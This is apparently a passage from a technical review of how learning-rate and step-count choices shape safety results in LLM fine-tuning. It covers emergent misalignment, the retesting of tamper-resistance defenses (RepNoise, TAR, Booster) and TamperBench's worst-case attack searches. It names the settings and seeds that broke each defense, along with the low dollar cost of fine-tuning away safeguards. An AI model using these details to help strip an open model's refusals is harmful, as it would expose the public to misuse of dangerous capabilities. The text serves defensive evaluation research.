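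The gaps were small. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest was 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness. Training loss correlated with the alignment score at 0.84, so lower loss went with worse alignment. On 200 ordinary user questions, the largest gap was about 4 points and the correlation was weaker, at 0.51. A set of 24 questions from earlier work gave gaps of 16 and 17 points, but these are probably noise, because Zhang and colleagues also got gaps of 10 to 19 points when they cut their larger question sets down to 24.

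In this experiment, the schedule mattered mostly because it affected how well the model fitted the data. But the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues' example training curves come from rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, only a factor of three apart. Over a wider range, the relationship might not hold, as Rofin and colleagues found for general ability. Schreiber and Goldstein's low-rate GPT-4o run gives some reason to expect this, since it removed about three-quarters of the misalignment but hardly reduced performance on the training task. Task performance differs from training loss, but it also measures how much the model has learned from the data.

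Training loss also has the drawback of depending on the data. Some text is more predictable than other text, so a model with a loss of 0.8 on code and one with a loss of 0.8 on medical advice weren't necessarily trained equally hard.

Distance in weight space avoids that problem because it measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values. But it counts movement in all directions equally, and a model's behavior is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. With LoRA, the distance must be computed from the product (α/r)BA rather than from A and B separately, since doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged.

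Shenfeld and colleagues compared several such measures in a small experiment. They trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. With 15 learning rates, two types of schedule and intermediate checkpoints, they had about 500 runs for each training method. They measured how well each measure predicted forgetting using R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for. Measures of weight change had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58.

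The best predictor, with an R² of 0.96, was the KL divergence from the starting model. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer y:

KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability distribution and p is the fine-tuned model's, and the KL divergence is averaged over prompts from the new task. If the original model refuses a request 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model refuses it 50% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37, counting only whether the model refuses. If the fine-tuned model refuses only 10% of the time, it is 1.76. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL still predicted forgetting fairly well, with an R² of 0.71.

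Later evidence is less favorable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets (a linear R² of about 0.27). A larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained on MMLU questions, one kind of training data gave a KL of 3.0 and a 14.0% drop on other tasks, while another gave a KL of 9.2 and an 11.9% drop. Similar amounts of forgetting also came with very different KLs on different training tasks. Llama-3.2-1B lost about a quarter of its performance on other tasks after supervised training on either an instruction-following dataset or an arithmetic game, but the KL was 61 for the instruction-following dataset and 1,255 for the arithmetic game.

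KL has two more problems as an axis for safety results. First, it depends on the prompts used to compute it. In experiments like the one with the elephants, a model could stay close to the original on the training prompts but change a great deal on others. Second, computing KL on harmful requests would catch that change, but the horizontal axis would then partly measure the outcome itself. A model that stops refusing necessarily has a high KL on those requests, so a neat curve would be weak evidence of what caused the change.

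| Horizontal axis | Known before training? | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate × steps | Yes | Effects of a high rate that more steps can't reproduce |
| Training loss | No | Drift that differs between runs with the same loss |
| Distance in weight space | No | Whether the movement affected behavior |
| KL from the starting model | No | Changes on prompts outside the chosen set |

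Every report should therefore give the learning rate and the number of steps, since another group needs them to repeat the experiment. Additional plots of the response against loss and KL are useful. For example, if two datasets give different response curves against learning rate but the same curve against training loss, the model may simply be learning one of them faster.

### When is a grid necessary?

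A two-dimensional grid varies the learning rate and the number of steps separately. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) contains a simple one, with four learning rates and a test every 100 steps, for a robot learning to put mugs on plates. At the highest rate, performance on every kind of test fell to near zero. At lower rates, the robot still did well on the trained task and kept more of its general skills, but it did worse in unfamiliar versions of the task. Within the range tested, a low-rate run did not go through the same combinations of results as a high-rate run, though it eventually would if the rate only changed the speed of training.

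A small grid can check the product rule directly if both axes use the same spacing. In this example each value is four times the previous one, and the cells show rate times steps:

| Learning rate | 100 steps | 400 steps | 1,600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Three of the cells have a product of 0.04. If the refusal rates in those cells differ by no more than runs with different seeds do, a single axis is enough for this model and dataset, at least within this range. If they differ by more, the paper needs to show the whole grid.

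A claim that a safeguard or a flaw survives fine-tuning needs a grid of learning rates and step counts, unless the researchers have already checked the product rule in their own setup. So does a comparison between two papers that used different rates and different numbers of steps. An existence claim does not need a grid. Saving checkpoints gives results at several step counts from a single run, although a decaying schedule makes it harder to compare a checkpoint with a finished run. A group that can vary only one of the two for a robustness claim should usually vary the learning rate, because in the Qwen experiment even 50 times the predicted number of steps could not always make up for a rate that was too low.

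## Should the step axis come from checkpoints or from separate runs?

A group that wants refusal rates at 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps can train once for 400 steps and save a checkpoint at each of those points, or it can train four models from the same start, each for its own number of steps. Using checkpoints requires 400 steps of training, while separate runs require 750. Either way, the group has four models to test, so the saving matters less when testing costs more than training.

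If the learning rate is constant, both designs produce the same models as long as the seed, the batches and any warmup are the same, because a run's state at step 100 does not depend on whether another 300 steps follow. If the rate decays, the models differ because the schedule depends on the run's planned length.

### What decay does to the sum

Suppose that the learning rate falls in a straight line from r to zero over T steps. After t steps, the rates add up to about

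r × t × (1 − t/2T)

At step 100 of a 400-step run, the learning rate has only fallen to 0.75r. It has averaged 0.875r, so its sum over those steps is 87.5r. By the end of a 100-step run, the rate has fallen to zero, with an average of 0.5r and a sum of 50r.

| Step | Sum at a checkpoint of the 400-step run | Rate at that checkpoint | Sum for a finished run of that length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
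| 50 | 46.9r | 0.875r | 25r |
| 100 | 87.5r | 0.75r | 50r |
| 200 | 150r | 0.5r | 100r |
| 400 | 200r | 0 | 200r |

If refusals fell to 50% whenever the sum reached 87.5r, the threshold dose would be 100 steps when measured from checkpoints and 175 steps when measured from separate runs.

Plotting the response against the sum would remove this discrepancy, but not the difference in final rates. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so a model that trains at a high rate keeps jumping around the minimum of the loss. In the earlier example of a single weight with loss w²/2, if each gradient has random noise with standard deviation σ, a small constant rate η leaves the weight scattered around the minimum with a standard deviation of about σ√(η/2). Cutting the rate to a quarter halves the scatter, while more steps at the same rate don't reduce it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains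 the same idea by comparing the loss to a river valley, where a high rate carries the model along the valley floor and decay stops it bouncing between the walls.

It is less clear how much this settling changes a safety score. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which runs of about 300 steps with different schedules had similar alignment scores when their training losses were similar. This result is more reassuring for a plot against training loss than for one against steps, because a mid-run checkpoint and a finished run of the same length may well have different losses.

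Learning-rate decay may also affect how a model responds to later training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that skipping decay in pre-training improved performance after fine-tuning. A model organism saved mid-run might therefore respond differently to safety training than one from a finished run.

### The same problem in pretraining

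Researchers who study pretraining, a language model's initial training, met this problem several years ago when fitting scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and measured losses partway through runs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out that these losses were higher than in runs whose schedules matched their length, which made short training look worse than it was. They argued that this contributed to Kaplan's advice to use extra compute mainly for larger models. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

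Later work suggests that decay explains only a small part of that disagreement, so a mismatched schedule does not always change the conclusion. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, gave every run a matching schedule, which took about twice the compute. The exponent that relates the best model size to compute moved only from 0.60 to 0.57, still well above the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends including intermediate checkpoints when fitting scaling laws.

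Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, proposed a remedy that takes less compute. They trained at a constant rate, and whenever they wanted a finished model they copied the run and quickly lowered the copy's rate to zero. With a cooldown of 20% of the steps, the copies matched the loss of separate runs with cosine schedules. Hägele and colleagues estimated that this method would have cut the compute for Hoffmann and colleagues' models by more than half. Model developers have since adopted it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes branching cooldowns off a main run that continued at a constant rate.

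A branch that leaves the main run at step k and spends a fraction c of its total length on the cooldown ends at step k/(1 − c). *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), a paper on gravitational waves, uses this formula to plan such branches. With 20% cooldowns, branches that leave at steps 40, 80, 160 and 320 end at 50, 100, 200 and 400. The main run takes 320 steps and the cooldowns take 150, for a total of 470. Every branch ends at a learning rate of zero, and its learning rates sum to 0.9r times its length. The saved copy has to include the optimizer's state and the position in the data, because restarting from the weights alone would reset Adam's running estimates.

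Fine-tuning runs are much shorter than the runs in these studies. Hägele and colleagues used a 10,000-step cooldown in one long run, and noted that a cooldown must be long enough in absolute terms. A 50-step fine-tuning run would have a ten-step cooldown. A group that wants to use branches should first compare one with a separate run of the same length.

Hägele and colleagues also tried averaging the weights over a window of recent steps, which needs no cooldown and closed part of the gap in loss. Kempner Institute's *Anytime Pretraining* explores the same approach. Weight averaging is a poor fit for safety measurements, since Kwak and colleagues found that a moving average of the weights itself helped preserve safety, so it could hide the damage the experiment is meant to measure.

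If a paper only needs to rank two datasets or defenses, mid-run checkpoints may be enough. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared warmup lengths in a small language model before and after 5,000 steps of decay. The ranking by loss mostly stayed the same, but parts of it changed at higher peak rates. Robustness claims depend on high rates, so a mid-run ranking is riskier for those claims.

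### Why checkpoints are not independent

The checkpoint at step 200 is the checkpoint at step 100 plus another 100 updates. Both come from the same seed, so if an unusual early batch made the model refuse less, every later checkpoint was trained from the weights that batch changed. A smooth curve through ten checkpoints may only show that a model changes gradually during training. It is weak evidence that another seed would give the same curve.

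Suppose the seed shifts all of a run's refusal rates up or down together, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each checkpoint adds an independent error of 1 point. The average over four checkpoints of one run has a standard error of √(16 + 1/4), or about 4.0 points. Four independent runs would give √(17/4), or about 2.1. A researcher who treats the checkpoints as independent will therefore draw error bars about half as long as they should be. Asking more test questions would reduce only the 1-point error.

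The shared seed helps when measuring how much a run changed. The shift from the seed cancels out when comparing steps 100 and 200 of one run, so the difference has a standard error of √2, or 1.4 points. Comparing two runs with different seeds raises the standard error to √34, or 5.8 points. Real runs drift apart as training continues, so the cancellation is never this complete, but checkpoints are still more sensitive than separate runs to changes within a run.

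The best use of checkpoints is therefore to save them from several runs with different seeds, plot one line per seed, and count runs instead of checkpoints when computing confidence intervals. In the insecure-code experiments of Schreiber and Goldstein, three open-weight models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other, which checkpoints from a single run could not have revealed.

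### A defense that lasted one epoch

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested a defense against emergent misalignment and found that whether it worked depended on the number of training steps. They identified 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that make the model more or less misaligned. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the loss whenever one of these features moved in the misaligned direction. They trained on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice in batches of 64, which is about 92 steps per epoch.

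After one epoch, 40% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned without the penalty. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A much stronger one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent.

With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. One model with an intermediate penalty reached about 32% after two epochs. The penalized features were still suppressed, so the behavior apparently arose through other internal mechanisms. Penalizing a larger set of features kept misalignment lower, which supports this explanation. A paper that stopped training after one epoch could have reported the defense as robust.

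The longer runs used the constant rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ mentioned earlier, which is half the peak of the decaying schedule. For finished runs of any given length, the learning rates add up to the same total under both schedules, such as 0.00345 over 92 steps. In the table above, checkpoints from a 400-step run at a constant r/2 would have sums of 25r, 50r, 100r and 200r, the same as the four separate runs.

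The two schedules still reach the same sum differently. Halfway through the epoch, the decaying run's sum is 0.0026 and the constant run's is 0.0017. By the end, the decaying run's learning rate has fallen to zero, while the constant run is still training at its full rate. The decaying run also starts at twice the constant rate, which could matter if high rates have effects that extra steps at a lower rate can't reproduce.

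The epochs of the longer runs are comparable with each other because the rate never changed, so each checkpoint is equivalent to a finished run at that rate. Penalty strengths are also comparable at the same epoch. But subtracting a one-epoch result under decay from the 32% would not isolate the effect of the second epoch, because the schedule changed as well. Equal sums make it plausible that misalignment would return as strongly if the rate decayed to zero over two epochs, but only a decayed run could confirm it.

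### Choosing a design

Checkpoints are the right choice when the learning rate is constant, or when the claim is about how a model changes during a particular run. Being able to use checkpoints is a good reason to choose a constant rate for research. *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, used a constant rate with no warmup or cooldown. In *alignment drift notes*, awestover usually advises against learning-rate decay for experiments on whether further training makes a model's alignment drift.

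Separate runs are the right choice when the claim is about finished models trained for different lengths of time with a decaying learning rate. Such schedules are common, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that, in pretraining, linear decay to zero gave the lowest loss when the researchers fixed the run length in advance. Cooldown branches take less compute and can replace separate runs if they pass the check against a separate run. When only checkpoints of a decaying run are available, the paper should give the planned length and the schedule so that readers can calculate the sums.

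Some hosted services don't provide intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein got only the final GPT-4o model from OpenAI's service, so they tried to create checkpoints by training on pieces of the dataset in sequence. Small pieces had no measurable effect, and large ones skipped over the point where the model changed. Separate full runs avoid this problem.

A claim about early stopping needs checkpoints, even when the learning rate decays, because the checkpoint is the model a user would keep. For DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping at step 8 of 40, before misalignment appears. Their methods section doesn't specify a learning-rate schedule. If the rate fell linearly to zero over the 40 steps, the learning rates would sum to 7.2r by step 8, compared with 4r for a run planned to last eight steps. The shorter run might well be just as safe, but it might not have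 learned the task, which the model must do for the advice to be useful. "Stop a 40-step run at step 8" and "train for eight steps" are therefore separate claims that need separate tests.

Researchers also need to test the stopping point on seeds they did not use to choose it. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A user who took the stopping point from the first seed would have stopped the second run 12 steps too late.

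## How wide a range of settings should the sweep cover?

How wide the range needs to be depends on whose training the claim is about. Domenic Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise, their defense against harmful fine-tuning, at learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, a 2.7-fold range. TamperBench searches from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, a 1,000-fold range.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish whether an average user will remove a model's safeguards by accident from whether any adversary can remove them on purpose. A sweep should cover the settings ordinary users are likely to choose when it tests for accidental removal, and whatever an attacker has the resources to try when it tests for deliberate removal.

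### Ordinary deployers

Software documentation is the best available guide to what ordinary users do. Many users will try a few values besides the default, so a sweep should extend above and below it. For full fine-tuning, a factor of four on either side of Hugging Face's 2 × 10⁻⁵ gives a range of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. For LoRA, the same margin around its recipe's 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴. On a hosted service, the sweep should cover the full range that the interface accepts.

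Some claims about ordinary use are based on much gentler training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a defense called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR first scrambles a model's internal representations of dangerous knowledge, then repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks, adjusting the weights each time so that the attack would fail. Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions whose answers require expertise close to what a weapons-maker would need.

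They also wanted to show that harmless fine-tuning leaves the safeguard in place. They trained a protected model on economics texts for two epochs, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The economics gain shows that the model learned something from the training, but the learning rate was only 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the Hugging Face default.

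Qi and colleagues ran a similar test at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 steps, using text that TAR was designed to leave alone. This time the model recovered much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. The data and the length of training also differed, so the learning rate may not fully explain the different result. Still, a user who accepted the default would be closer to the second experiment than to the first.

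TamperBench also includes training on harmless text, using 1,350 excerpts from books. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the StrongREJECT score averaged 0.35 after full and LoRA fine-tuning on this text, compared with 0.85 after the deliberate attacks. However, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful setting in both cases, which no ordinary deployer would do. The 0.35 is therefore closer to an upper limit on accidental damage than to the typical amount.

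### What an attacker can afford

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defense can only increase the effort an attack takes, so a claim of resistance means little unless it states how much fine-tuning was tested. Papers usually give this amount in steps, but the compute each step takes depends on the size of the model, the size of the batch and the length of the texts.

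A standard approximation converts steps into arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per weight to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more per weight to compute the gradient. Training a model with 8 billion weights for 1,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens therefore requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for 1,000 × 64 × 512 = 32.8 million tokens.

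An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision, and real training programs might achieve 40% of that. At that 40% rate, the run would take about 66 minutes. The table assumes a rental price of $3 an hour.

| Steps | Operations | Time on one GPU | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes | $1 |
| 500 | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 33 minutes | $2 |
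| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 hours | $3 |
| 5,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 hours | $16 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours | $33 |

The estimate agrees reasonably well with measurements. Qi and colleagues used a profiling tool to count the operations in their 1,000-step runs on an 8-billion-parameter model with batches of 64. They got between 7 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, depending on the dataset and on whether they used LoRA. They spread each run over four H100s, since full fine-tuning with Adam normally needs more memory than one H100 has. Using four GPUs shortens the run but leaves the total GPU time about the same.

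By this measure, a defense that holds for 5,000 steps costs the attacker about $14 more than one that holds for 500. The attacker also has to find data, write code and search for a setting that works, but a search of 40 runs of 1,000 steps each would cost only about $130. A hobbyist could easily afford these sums, so a robustness claim about a model of this size should cover thousands of steps and many attempts.

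In their threat model, Tamirisa and colleagues cap the attacker's compute at a "significant fraction" of the compute used to pretrain the model. An attacker with that much compute could train a model without safeguards from scratch. This is a sensible limit, but it allows far more than the 1,000 to 5,000 steps they give as examples. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. A run of 5,000 steps uses about 1/90,000 of that compute. Even 1% of the pretraining compute would cost only about $15,000 at the prices above.

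Sweeps take more compute and memory on larger models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of deliberate tampering with the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and running such models takes substantial compute and expertise. Memory may be a bigger obstacle than computation. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses only 22 billion of its weights for each token, so 1,000 steps would take about three GPU-hours by the same formula. But all 235 billion weights must be in memory, which takes 470 gigabytes in bfloat16, or at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs before training begins.

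The relevant budget is that of the best-equipped person who would be willing to publish a tampered model, not that of the average attacker, because most attackers don't need to do the training themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can tamper with a model and pass the result on to many others. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

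### Two defenses, retested

Qi, who led the 2023 Alpaca experiment, also led the most careful study of how much the range matters. The team retested two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, using the models their developers had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defenses were meant to resist, and mostly kept to settings the original papers had covered. Their changes were small enough that a reader might not expect them to matter.

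RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions look like random noise. In the original tests, the protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original code always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues reused the code, data and learning rates but shuffled the examples, and ran each condition with five seeds. The published results fell within the range they observed. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, however, fine-tuning with the worst of the five seeds made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

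An attacker can rerun a failed attack with another seed, so the worst seed matters more than the average. If 40% of seeds break a defense, a single run has a 60% chance of missing the problem, while five runs have an 8% chance.

The training code mattered too. The original RepNoise code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding that makes texts in a batch equally long. When Qi and colleagues switched to the standard Hugging Face trainer and computed the loss only on the answers, the attack broke the defense more consistently. Two papers can therefore report the same learning rate, steps and batch size but compute the loss on different tokens.

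A re-evaluation of TAR repeated three attacks from the original paper, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 steps. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the repeat runs, which used five seeds, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once. The model had scored about 70% before TAR was applied.

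They then changed the schedule. One of the original attacks sometimes failed with 30 steps of warmup followed by a constant rate, but succeeded consistently with 100 steps of warmup and a cosine decay. Under the original schedules, the training loss shot up in the first few steps because the gradients were enormous, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. TAR's protection may have depended partly on this instability, which a slower warmup avoids. A sweep over learning rates alone would have found this weakness only with some luck, so tests of robustness claims should vary the schedule as well.

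Qi and colleagues also criticize the TAR paper for reporting the average over 28 attacks, which it called adversaries. In the biosecurity tests, 20 of these were variants of the same procedure on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defense. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two raised it to 65%, the average would still be only 31%. Adding more settings that the defense resists would lower the average further without making the model safer. The headline figure for a robustness claim should be the worst case.

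### Thousands of steps or hundreds?

Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They later found that the software for distributing data across GPUs had used a default seed instead of the ones they chose. As a result, the test attacks presented examples in orders that had already appeared during TAR's training.

After correcting this, they found that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data, but resistance was consistent for 500 steps. Their revised tests use 500 steps by default and run each attack with three seeds. Across 26 attacks, TAR's accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 35.2%, against 61% to 66% for the other defenses they tested. TAR therefore improved on earlier methods, but over far fewer steps than the first version of the paper suggested.

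The revised paper also shows how much a defense can depend on the attacks used to build it. One kind of attack, which trained the model first on harmless text and then on biosecurity text, raised accuracy to 58.7% when TAR had not been trained against it. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the simulated attacks, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. Defenders can therefore patch a known weakness, but a test suite needs settings that they did not train against.

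Other defenses have the same problem as TAR. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review by Casper and colleagues found that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but in other researchers' tests the best defenses lasted several hundred. In his talk, Casper gave a lower estimate of "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". These figures are imprecise because steps are not a standard unit. But a tenfold gap is hard to explain by batch size alone, and the two retested defenses show how the original figures could be too high.

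Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Casper estimated that this improves resistance about tenfold, which would raise it from several hundred steps to several thousand. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, is one of two that Casper and colleagues credit with greatly reducing a model's knowledge of biological risks through such filtering. But OpenAI's 2025 study of the worst that attackers could do with its open-weight gpt-oss models found one version of filtering ineffective. Filtering also seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A step count from a filtering experiment is therefore weak evidence of how long refusals would last.

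### A search across 21 models

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for the worst one. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, with and without LoRA. Six trained the model on harmful examples in various forms, and the ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

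For each pair of model and fine-tuning method, they ran 40 trials. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, chose the settings:

| Setting | Range searched |
| --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Steps | 16 to 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| LoRA rank, where used | 8 to 64 |
| Prompt format | Three alternatives |

They did not search settings for the ninth method, because each run cost seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run.

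They discarded any of the 40 trials in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. They then reported the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and the worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller searches on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reached 0.88 and 0.93.

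An attacker could afford this search. With 16 examples per step and at most 2,048 tokens per example, the longest run on a single GPU would process about 34 million tokens. That is almost the same number as in the worked example above, and would take about an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model. All 40 trials would cost no more than about $130, excluding testing.

The 10% capability bound made a large difference for some models. Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, so it had to score at least 53% afterward to stay within the bound. Without the bound, the full fine-tuning run with the highest StrongREJECT score left the model at 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Such a model complies with harmful requests but probably couldn't help anyone much. Loosening the bound to 20% also raised the harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models, so papers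 should always report the bound alongside a worst-case score.

The sweep should run from a learning rate small enough that the model hardly changes to one large enough that some runs exceed the bound. If the most harmful run within the bound is at the edge of the range, the true worst case may lie outside the range, so the researchers should extend it and search again.

Hossain and colleagues then asked whether defenses would do better if they were tuned as carefully as the attacks. On three models, they searched for the best settings for Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, and for a version of TAR. They deliberately kept the attack weak during this search, so it lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of its training data was harmful. Afterwards they searched again for the best attack on each tuned defense, at both weak and full strength.

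Tuning helped against the weak attack. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B with the tuned version of Booster, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the tuned version of TAR. But every combination of model and defense scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack. A paper that tested only the weak attack could have presented Booster as a near-complete solution for Qwen3-8B.

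### What a bounded claim is worth

These defenses can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare them with safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that such a safe can be opened, but they find the rating useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. A fine-tuning defense could come with a similar statement of the training methods, datasets, learning rates, schedules, number of steps and number of attempts it withstood.

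The comparison with a safe is imperfect because a guard or the police may arrive during the fifteen minutes that a safe holds out, whereas nobody will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded a model. An attack that succeeds once can also be shared with everyone. Delay alone is therefore worth little, and the bound has to be high enough that the cost deters attackers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 500 steps is nowhere near high enough. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

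Bounded resistance is more valuable against accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service will usually stop after a few epochs and is not searching for the most damaging setting. Qi and colleagues count protection against this kind of harmless fine-tuning as progress, provided that the paper says this is what it offers. The weak attack in TamperBench resembles another common accident, in which a dataset contains a few bad examples. At 16 examples per step, 64 steps with 2% harmful data would include about 20 harmful examples. A company worried about such stray examples would have good reason to use the tuned version of Booster on Qwen3-8B, as long as the documentation also reported the score of at least 0.82 under a determined attack.

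## How should a limited compute budget be spent on a sweep?

When the model is large or the safety tests are slow, a group may be able to do only a couple of dozen runs. The best way to use them depends on whether the group wants to find the worst case or draw a response curve.

In a search for the worst case, most runs should be near the settings that have done the most damage so far. A response curve instead needs fixed learning rates, evenly spaced on a log scale, including some that have no effect and some that break the model. Without runs at both ends, a reader can't tell where the effect starts.

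### Grid, random and adaptive search

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. Four learning rates, three batch sizes and two schedules make 24 runs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that with 60 runs and six hyperparameters, a grid can try only about two values of each, because 60^(1/6) ≈ 2.

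Random search draws a new value of every option for each run, so 60 runs try 60 different learning rates. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2012 that this often beats a grid when only a few options matter, because a grid repeats the same few values of those options. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) models random search's chance of success using the share of the search space that counts as a hit, regardless of how many options the search covers. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a group can also add random runs later, but must fix the size of a grid in advance.

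Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next setting. In Bayesian optimization, a statistical model predicts the score at every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program picks a setting where the prediction is high or very uncertain, trains with it, and updates the statistical model with the result. Optuna, which chose the 40 trials in TamperBench, works this way.

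With few runs, adaptive search is not reliably better than random search. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search*, gave each method 30 trials to find good LoRA settings. On grade-school mathematics, random search reached 59.1%, standard Bayesian optimization 57.3% and Optuna 54.1%. On a coding test, Optuna reached 27.4% and random search 23.2%. Their method, which uses a language model to encode what each option does, beat all three on both tests. But without its added components, the search tended to keep the learning rate nearly fixed, which would be a serious fault in a safety sweep.

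### Why adaptive trials do not make a curve

The 40 trials of TamperBench's adaptive search don't form a response curve for learning rate, because each trial could also change the number of steps, the schedule, the prompt format and the LoRA rank. If a trial at 10⁻⁴ ran for 1,024 steps and its neighbor at 2 × 10⁻⁴ ran for 16, a line between them would show harm falling as the rate rises, even though the shorter training could explain the drop.

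Random search has a milder version of this problem. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) warns that random search makes the relationship between settings and performance harder to interpret. Still, it varies the other settings independently of the learning rate, so averaging many trials within a band of learning rates gives a fair estimate of the average response there. Adaptive search does not keep the settings independent. For example, if high learning rates do best in short runs, it will mostly pair high rates with short runs.

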